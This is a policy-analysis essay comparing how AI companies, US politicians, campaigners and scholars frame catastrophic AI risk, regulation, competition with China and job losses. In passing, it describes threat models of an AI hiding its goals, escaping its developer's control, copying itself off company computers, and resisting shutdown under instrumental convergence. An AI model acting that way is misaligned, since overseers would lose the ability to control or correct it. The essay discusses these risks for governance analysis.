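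Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Its 2025 predecessor covered only the first two. Meta announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Policy | How large the harm must be | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No number; existential threats or destabilized global systems | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
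| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" or "significant", with no number in the main text | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, loss of control |
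| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | "Severe, large-scale outcomes" | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

The last column includes neither mass unemployment nor a Chinese lead in AI. Anthropic comes closest to the national-defeat meaning of "catastrophic". It worries about automated research partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

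Anthropic's policy also contains a version of the handicap argument that applies to companies. GovAI notes that in earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Speaker Johnson's argument about China has the same structure but concerns countries. Anthropic, however, concludes that outside bodies should set rules for all the leading developers. Congress can set such rules for American companies but not for Chinese ones.

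### Anthropic's framework and Anthropic's bill

In June 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed proposal to governments, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which asked for rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Unlike the other three, automated research does no damage by itself. Anthropic included it because AI that does AI research could make the other dangers arrive sooner or grow worse.

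The company recommended SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" to lawmakers, although it declines to use any statutory definition in its own policy. A law needs a threshold that a court can apply, so this difference isn't dishonest, but it makes the threshold in a company's proposed bill poor evidence of what the company fears.

The framework would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. To leave out small companies, it would apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Unlike California's law, Anthropic's framework would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. But it keeps California's rule that a loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and the exception for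 tests designed to bring out deceptive behavior. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same case under Anthropic's framework for not reporting the Hugging Face breach, which happened a month later.

Anthropic gave lawmakers several options for the power to block a dangerous model. A government agency could block a model if, for example, an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could limit the agency's power, perhaps by making it go to court or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. In its public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic promised "regulatory authority with teeth".

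In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, in which the company had chosen some of the most restrictive options. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to reach casualty or damage thresholds like SB 53's and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

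The word "imminent" is especially problematic for loss of control. Investigators may be able to watch a terrorist plot develop, but a model that conceals its goals may give no warning of an escape. By the time the Commerce Department could prove that an escape was imminent, it might be too late for a court order to stop it.

Safety advocates attacked the October draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and objected that evaluators could certify themselves. In June, Anthropic had wanted the government to set standards for evaluators and look into licensing them, and had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. It is hard to see how the draft met that condition, since it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside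 evaluation and incident reporting.

Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of not blocking it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the court could issue an order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a judge who had found one would hardly ignore it when weighing the harms. Calvin's other worry seems more serious. He thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a dangerous model, partly because it would stop state courts and legislatures from doing so.

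Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that a spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days, the company's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

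### What campaigners could get people to sign

Campaigners have mostly avoided numbers. In May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the best-known statement, a 22-word sentence that says "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It is precise about the harm but proposes no policy. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act three years later.

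Two months before that statement, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

In October 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The proposal's introduction listed many dangers, including people becoming economically obsolete, the loss of freedom and control, threats to national security, and possible extinction. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.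 The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People who disagree about whether or when to slow down can agree that having the tools would be useful.

These cases suggest that statements that are vague about the harm attract different signatories from those that are vague about the remedy. Company executives can easily sign a warning about extinction that proposes no action, but a pause or a ban would stop their own work. Bannon and Rice could both sign a call for a ban because neither was building superintelligence and each could choose a reason from a long list. If this is right, campaigners who want support from both parties should accept different reasons for a measure,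 but to win the companies' support they should be flexible about the measure itself.

Still, a handful of statements can't prove this. The organizers chose whom to approach, and politicians were much more familiar with AI in 2025 than in 2023. Bannon might have signed the 2023 statement if asked in 2025. Only employees could sign the 2026 letter, so it could not have drawn a wide range of politicians and doesn't help settle the question. Most people also risk little by signing a statement, so a long list of signers may be weak evidence of who would support an actual bill.

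### The scholars' camps

Some scholars reject the campaigners' whole approach. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors responded to the 2023 pause letter by arguing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with it. They pointed to exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They hold existing companies responsible and want regulators to enforce transparency and accountability now. In their view, warnings about runaway machines distract regulators from doing so.

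Gabriele Ferri and Inte Gloerich's *Risk and Harm* (2023) uses narrative theory to compare two sides of this dispute: the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with "existential risk", and DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, which is concerned with "ongoing harm". The study explains what the two sides disagree about, but it can't show how many people hold a position in between, because it covers only two organizations that were already arguing with each other.

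In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and also found two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. The groups still had common ground, as 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resist being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to read them.

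In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analyzed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80 percent of the collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics, rather than between the two. This is strong evidence of separate communities, but it doesn't show that their members fear different things, because researchers also choose co-authors who have useful skills or work nearby.

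The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggests that the two fears may be connected. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with smaller harms that accumulate until society can no longer withstand a shock. If the accumulative account is correct, someone who fights disinformation today is also working against catastrophe. SB 53's definition requires a single incident, so it would miss this kind of catastrophe.

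### The calls to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 appeal brought company leaders much closer to the campaigners. Altman supported it and warned against both losing control of powerful systems and concentrating power over AI in a few hands, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The second fear is largely missing from the company policies. Altman also supported safety tests and independent auditors, and said that pacing did not mean stopping.

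In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned his appeal into a plan for legislation. It proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The plan went well beyond the bill his company had been circulating in October, which dealt with blocking a model's release or use.

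OpenAI followed on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI did not specify the first limit, so nobody can yet tell how soon it would slow anyone down.

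### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In the classic account of this problem, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep new competitors out. We can test the charge by asking who would gain from a slowdown.

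How a slowdown affects the leading company depends on its rules. Suppose that company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company has to wait 90 days between generations of models, the gap stays at about four months. If instead no company may go beyond a certain level of capability for a year, the rival catches up after four months. Amodei's waiting period resembles the first rule and would tend to protect whoever is ahead. OpenAI's limits could work more like the second, which would hurt the leader more.

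The companies' interests only partly explain their positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the strongest public models and could benefit from a rule that preserved the current ranking. But they would also lose revenue, and Chinese developers, whom an American law would not bind, could catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors than Google does, because Google could rely on advertising revenue during a delay. Musk's xAI supported the September call although preserving the ranking would have left it behind. Nvidia's opposition is easier to explain, because companies would buy its chips more slowly. Meta's opposition is harder to explain, because it would lose from a waiting period but might gain from a ceiling. Sacks also has an interest, as a venture capitalist whose industry invests in AI startups.

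Anthropic's exemptions count against the simplest version of the charge. Under its June framework, a startup with $100 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no new duties. But if it built its products on a frontier model, it would have to wait longer for a better one, and if it grew into a serious competitor, it would have to pay for compliance just as it began to catch up. Those costs would probably be small for a company that could spend $1 billion a year on research.

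The October draft looks more like capture in Stigler's sense than the November plan does. It would have replaced state laws with a federal law that made it hard for the government to act against a company like Anthropic. Hashim thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone. But fearing an unpredictable government is different from wanting to keep competitors out, and the Trump administration had already acted against Anthropic.

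Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups. Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from SB 53. OpenAI answers such suspicions by saying it wants shared rules because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models and described this as a competitive disadvantage.

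Public documents cannot establish what executives privately believe, because companies write them for regulators, investors and possible recruits. OpenAI's two definitions show how much the wording can depend on the reader. What a company gives up is better evidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the breach by introducing monitoring that added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Accepting that much overhead suggests that OpenAI believes the danger is real, but a company that mainly feared lawsuits or a government ban might have accepted it too.

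## Speeches and filings on lost jobs, lost markets and losing to China

Frontier AI laws and company safety policies mostly leave out mass unemployment and defeat by China, two losses that American politicians often warn about. Fear of China motivates the handicap argument against safety rules. Fear of economic loss can support opposite policies, because some speakers expect AI to destroy jobs and others expect regulation to destroy the AI industry.

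### The handicap argument from Paris to the 2026 slowdown fight

In February 2025, in his first major policy speech as vice president, JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Most of his case against regulation was economic. He warned that overregulation would prevent a new industrial revolution, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. When he turned to authoritarian governments, he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, according to The American Bazaar. Preventing theft is a reason for more control over the technology, and Vance kept it largely separate from his complaints about regulation.

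AI companies linked the two subjects a month later, when the White House asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for protection from state rules like those in California's vetoed SB 1047. It made the same argument about copyright, saying that limits on training data would hurt American developers while Chinese ones ignored them. A company can make this argument against many rules that cost it money, so the argument is weak evidence that any particular rule is bad.

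Google also asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a critique of the handicap argument, quotes this line.

That May, the argument was the theme of a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Announcing it, Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). Two years earlier, Sam Altman had told the Senate that he welcomed regulation. At this hearing he said it would be "disastrous" to make developers get their systems vetted before release, and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI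 Competitiveness*, 2025).

House Speaker Mike Johnson used the argument to defend a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He told reporters that if "deep blue states" regulated AI too heavily, the country could end up in "a compromised position against our enemies" (Daily Caller News Foundation). Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect", and that this would undercut efforts to stay ahead of China.

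In July 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan compared the AI contest to the space race and told agencies to keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also called for government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, research on how to understand and control AI systems, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The administration evidently thought some safety measures would not slow the country down. Most of the measures it accepted fell to government agencies or other industries, which left AI developers free to work as before.

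By 2026 Republican leaders routinely talked about AI this way. In March, five of them, including Johnson, said Congress must act to "beat China in the global AI race" (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Johnson told a technology forum that month that Congress should "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). Some Democrats agreed with him about the danger of delay. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote that slowing innovation would "ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (Liccardo, *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, 2026).

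Responding to the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, Trump allowed that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Johnson still opposed a moratorium because of China, but said that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His position is odd, because a voluntary slowdown gives China as much time to catch up as a compulsory one of the same length. Johnson may have assumed that a voluntary slowdown would be short, or he may object mainly to the government ordering one, in which case China isn't really why he opposes a moratorium.

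Two Democratic senators shared the fear of China but drew a different conclusion from it. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted to race China while regulating frontier models the way nuclear weapons and airplanes are regulated, and he doubted that AI needed "unlimited" self-improvement (Gioino 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). In December, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a halt to chip sales to China (Popli 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). The halt to chip sales at least addresses the obvious objection to a pause, since China would have a harder time catching up without the chips.

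### Does talk of survival end the debate?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the extreme form of the handicap argument, the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk that regulation could achieve. Abiri draws on company filings, congressional hearings, executive orders and speeches by American and Chinese officials, along with earlier research on regulation in other industries.

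The paper's main political claim is that talk of national security changes the kind of question legislators think they are answering. Ordinarily they might ask how much testing to require, who should pay for it, and which companies to exempt. Once they treat AI leadership as a matter of security, according to Abiri, these become "binary questions of national survival", and leniency looks like the only patriotic choice. Abiri sees something similar in Beijing, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept strict controls on content.

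This account of how the language works is plausible, and Johnson's remarks about enemies fit it well. But Abiri chose the quotations, so they show that some prominent people talk this way, but not how many. The paper also doesn't show that the language changed anyone's vote. The ten-year ban on state laws is hard for the theory to explain, because its supporters repeatedly invoked China and the Senate still removed it from the bill.

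Some of the quotations also fit the theory badly, because people can believe that the country is in a race for survival and still want rules. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Dario Amodei argued that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri cites this as framing that encourages acceleration rather than regulation, but in the same testimony Amodei asked Congress for a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models. In its 2025 filing, Anthropic likewise wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

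Another problem is that few politicians defend the "Regulation Sacrifice" as Abiri defines it. Trump and Altman both said they would accept some rules. They argue that particular rules would do more harm than good, and someone could hold that view even if all of Abiri's criticisms of the extreme version were correct.

### Four premises

A more moderate version of the argument still depends on four premises: that a country can win the race, that the American lead is small, that safety rules cause delays long enough to matter, and that China will not accept similar limits.

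Speakers at the Senate hearing disagreed about what winning the AI race meant. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, defined the winner as the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Countries can gain and lose market share, so by his definition the race never ends, and a delay of a few months would rarely put a country permanently behind. Cruz expected the leading country to shape the global order for a century. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, worried that the winner might not be a country at all.

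Abiri doubts that any lead would last, citing Stanford's *AI Index* on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. These figures somewhat exaggerate how fast China caught up. The best models were close to the highest achievable score on MMLU by then, so the gap had to shrink whoever was ahead, and such scores can't show whose models are better at hacking or designing chips.

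The best reason to think that a country could win comes from people who worry about losing control of AI. If AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, a lead of a few months might grow rather than shrink, because the leader's AI would improve itself faster than the follower's. Abiri's figures can't rule this out, because they come from a period when people still did nearly all of this research. But self-improving AI is also the kind that Amodei thinks people may fail to understand and control, so anyone who uses this scenario to argue that the race matters has to accept that winning it could be very dangerous.

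**The lead is small.** This premise holds up well. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, guessed that China was two to six months behind on language models and perhaps two years behind on chips. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. The gap is this small even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to figures Abiri cites.

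A small lead makes delay more dangerous, but it is also less likely to last even if nobody delays. If Chinese developers can usually catch up within six months, giving up a safety rule gains a few months of advantage at most. Anyone who uses the handicap argument has to explain why those months would be decisive, and the main candidate for an explanation is self-improving AI.

**Safety rules cause delays.** At the hearing, Altman gave the example of Europe, where OpenAI often launched new products late because of the approval process. That affected when Europeans could use a model, not when OpenAI could build the next one. Abiri gives a similar example from China, where Baidu waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot ERNIE. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates AI too, but it is also evidence that approvals are slow.

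Other examples in the paper have the same weakness. Abiri points out that the US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, but even 9.9 months is longer than Schmitt's highest estimate of the American lead. The paper also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said that clear regulation was the main thing that would help a market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. One of the paper's best cases is the British "regulatory sandbox", in which financial firms test new products under a regulator's supervision and find it easier to raise money afterward. But Cruz promised an AI sandbox bill at the May hearing as a way to *remove* regulation, so both sides can cite this example.

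The companies' testimony suggests that safety rules are not their main source of delay. Sheehy asked the four witnesses to name, in five words or less, what they needed from the government to win the race. They asked for electricians, AI education, easier construction, help to "run faster" and better supply-chain policy. None mentioned safety rules. Smith said that a federal wetlands permit for a data center took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. In another filing that October, OpenAI (2025) named electricity as a threat to the American lead. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight times as much as the United States.

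Some rules may save time. Three of the four witnesses wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set AI standards, and Altman said it could be helpful. Michael Intrator, who runs the data-center company CoreWeave, said standards speed up an industry's work by giving it a common vocabulary.

**China will not bind itself.** China does require companies to register their algorithms and pass security assessments under its 2023 rules, and 346 generative AI services had registered by March 2025. But these rules mainly control what a chatbot may tell the Chinese public. They don't limit how capable a model can become, so they are weak evidence that China would accept such a limit.

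China was also among the more than 60 countries that signed the Paris summit's pledge on responsible AI, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The pledge contained no binding limits, so signing it committed China to very little. Abiri reports that Beijing has warned against any framework that might contain its progress in AI. So the premise may well be true, but it is a prediction about how China would respond to an offer, and an American president could test it by making one. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on developing and testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

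### Where the argument is strong

The argument is strongest against rules that make every American developer wait. Suppose the American lead is four months, and American companies have to wait 75 days before each new generation of models while Chinese companies do not. The first wait would cut the lead to about a month and a half, and the second would put China ahead by a month.

The true loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models, for instance by training their own systems on those models' answers. Slowing American developers therefore slows Chinese developers too. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, each wait would use up only about five weeks of the lead, and China would not move ahead until the fourth generation. Nobody knows the actual fraction, but unless it is close to one, repeated waits would eventually use up a lead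 of a few months.

A lead can also help with safety. A company or country that is comfortably ahead can stop to investigate when a model behaves strangely, while one that is level with its rivals may feel unable to. Trump made a crude version of this point in September when he suggested that winning would help deal with AI's risks. But a lead helps only if the leader eventually gives up some of it for safety, so a government that refuses every delay to protect its lead gets no safety benefit from it.

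The handicap argument is weak against rules that require developers to publish a safety framework or report an escaped model. Those rules take staff time, but development continues while the staff write the report. The argument should therefore worry supporters of a pause a great deal and supporters of incident reporting very little. Politicians who say that "regulation" will hand the race to China, without saying which regulation, treat a pause and incident reporting as if they were the same.

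### Restrictions that fear of China supports

People who worry about losing to China often want more government control over AI, but only over some companies and countries. OpenAI's March 2025 filing opposed state safety laws but proposed dividing the world into three tiers, with China in the lowest tier and cut off from American AI systems. Countries in the top tier might have to protect model weights against theft and ban Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, along with Chinese models that created security risks. OpenAI would have gained from a ban on its competitors' models, but the security concern was real, since a government that can give orders to a developer might make it tamper with a model.

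Protecting model weights is the restriction with the widest appeal. It is meant to keep the weights from both Chinese spies and terrorists, so it appeals to people who fear national defeat as well as those who fear mass casualties. Good security may also make it harder for a misbehaving model to copy itself off its developer's computers. These measures cost money and can slow researchers slightly, but politicians seldom attack them as a handicap.

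Chip export controls are more divisive, because fear of China can be used to argue for or against them. Cantwell told the 2025 hearing that she supported strong export controls and that they were "not a trade strategy", meaning the president should not bargain them away. Cruz said President Biden's rule limiting chip exports to much of the world would have "handed over key markets to China". Smith wanted to keep chips out of Chinese hands but remove the caps on sales to other countries. The United States should sell China fewer chips if computing power decides the race, but if adoption decides it, each country that can't buy American chips may become a customer for Chinese ones.

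The disagreement shows that even people who fear losing to China most can't choose a policy from that fear alone, because they need a theory of how China would win. It also helps to know who would pay for a restriction. Export controls cost chipmakers money and waiting periods cost AI developers money, and each industry argues that the restriction it would pay for would help China.

### Jobs lost to AI, and an industry lost to regulation

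Bernie Sanders is the best-known speaker on AI and unemployment. His figure of nearly 100 million lost jobs, more than half the jobs in the country, came from a report his committee staff published in October 2025. The staff used ChatGPT to judge how much of the work in different occupations AI could take over. This method can suggest which tasks AI might be able to do, but it can't show how many employers would replace their workers or how many new jobs would appear. Sanders has asked for a moratorium on building data centers, which would slow AI down whatever its effect on employment.

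Other Democrats have listed jobs among several concerns about AI. In 2025, Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged their colleagues to oppose the annual defense bill if it blocked state AI laws. Blocking those laws would put "our children, our workers, our grid, and our planet at risk", they wrote, according to MeriTalk. Liccardo accepted that automation would cost jobs and wanted Democrats to prepare policies for it, but he rejected Sanders's moratorium because of China.

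Among Republicans, Josh Hawley has taken the threat to jobs most seriously. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Vance, by contrast, said in Paris that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers "really miss the point" (Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by the Vice President JD Vance*). He too promised to protect workers, but by letting the industry grow. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) reports that he listed a "pro-worker growth path" among the administration's four priorities for AI.

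In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026) places Sanders, Warren and the big unions in an anti-AI wing of the Democratic coalition, and Hawley and Steve Bannon in an anti-AI wing of the Republican one. He places Vance and David Sacks in the Republicans' pro-AI wing, and a smaller group of Democrats with ties to the technology industry in the Democrats' pro-AI wing. Saunders thinks the two anti-AI wings sound alike when they talk about corporate power and displaced workers but want different laws. He classified politicians and donors rather than voters, and did so by judgment, so his groupings are more useful for finding likely allies than for predicting votes.

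The other economic warning is that regulation will ruin the industry. In Paris, Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European caution. Cruz gave the fullest version of this warning at the May hearing. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He also said that European companies get only 6 percent of global funding for AI startups, and blamed European regulation.

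Cruz attributed the growth gap to technology and the shale boom, and European technology rules didn't cause the shale boom. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mostly on other things, including shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, and restrictive immigration policy. Bradford accepts that digital regulation imposes real costs, especially on small firms. The European comparison is therefore a fair warning about rules that startups can't afford, but it is less relevant to a law that covers only a few of the richest AI developers.

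Politicians often present the warning about ruining an industry together with the handicap argument, but resolving one would not resolve the other. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, and each could verify the other's compliance, the handicap argument against those limits would mostly disappear, but the industry would still lose revenue. A politician who still opposed the limits would be objecting to the cost of regulation rather than the danger of losing to China.

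The two economic warnings are harder to reconcile. When a company replaces workers with cheaper software, Cruz can count that as growth and Sanders as a disaster. Slower adoption would protect some of those workers, but Cruz fears that regulation would cause it. Hawley and Warner's reporting bill avoids this conflict because it would let employers replace workers and only require them to disclose it.

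### Counting the warnings

Quotations can show who made an argument and when, but it takes a systematic count to show whether politicians talk about China more than they talk about jobs, or whether either theme is becoming more common. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University, did such a count for the press, covering more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years. The number of articles that presented AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because total coverage of AI grew faster. Speeches about the AI race could likewise become more numerous while making up a smaller share of all speeches about AI.

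Counting words in Congress would also be difficult because lawmakers who mention China can want different policies. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that a Senate hearing in June 2026 showed bipartisan support for keeping the American lead. A search for "China" would put that hearing in the same category as Johnson's speeches, even though IANS reported that the lawmakers at the hearing wanted stronger safeguards. A useful count would have to record what each speaker wanted to do about China as well as the mention of it, and at least two people would need to code the same speeches independently to check that they agreed. Even then, some speeches would belong in several categories. In the first few paragraphs of his article, for example, Liccardo warns about China, concedes that AI will destroy jobs, and opposes a moratorium.

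## Experiments on which warnings persuade

Politicians choose warnings they expect to persuade an audience, but their speeches do not show whether the warnings work. Asking people whether a warning changed their minds is not much more reliable. After Noah Wilson gave people about three minutes' worth of material on AI's catastrophic risks, 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people are poor judges of how much their views have changed, and they can often guess which answer the researcher hopes to hear.

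A randomised survey experiment gets around this by comparing people who read a warning with people who did not, instead of asking people whether they changed their minds. Chance decides who reads the warning, so the groups should be alike in age, party and everything else, apart from accidental differences that shrink as the groups get larger. If 57 percent of those who read a warning want new rules, compared with 50 percent of those who did not, the warning probably caused the difference. Several of the tests that AI campaigners rely on lack such a comparison group, so they support narrower conclusions.

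### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) tested which warnings would get Americans to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different random sets. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. When researchers ask for ratings instead, people tend to rate every warning highly, so the results look alike.

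Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and came fourth even among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. If that pattern is real, Ted Cruz chose well for a Republican audience when he described his bill in terms of biological and nuclear threats.

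Focus groups complicate the jobs result, because participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children scored more consistently than those on any other theme, and Trippenbach and colleagues think children's safety appeals to both parties.

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but doesn't compare them with seeing no message, so the worst of the 18 messages might still persuade many people, and the best might persuade hardly anyone. The test also had no separate theme for a loss of control that falls short of extinction, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers. The researchers work for campaigning organizations that already favored everyday themes and chose the messages to compare.

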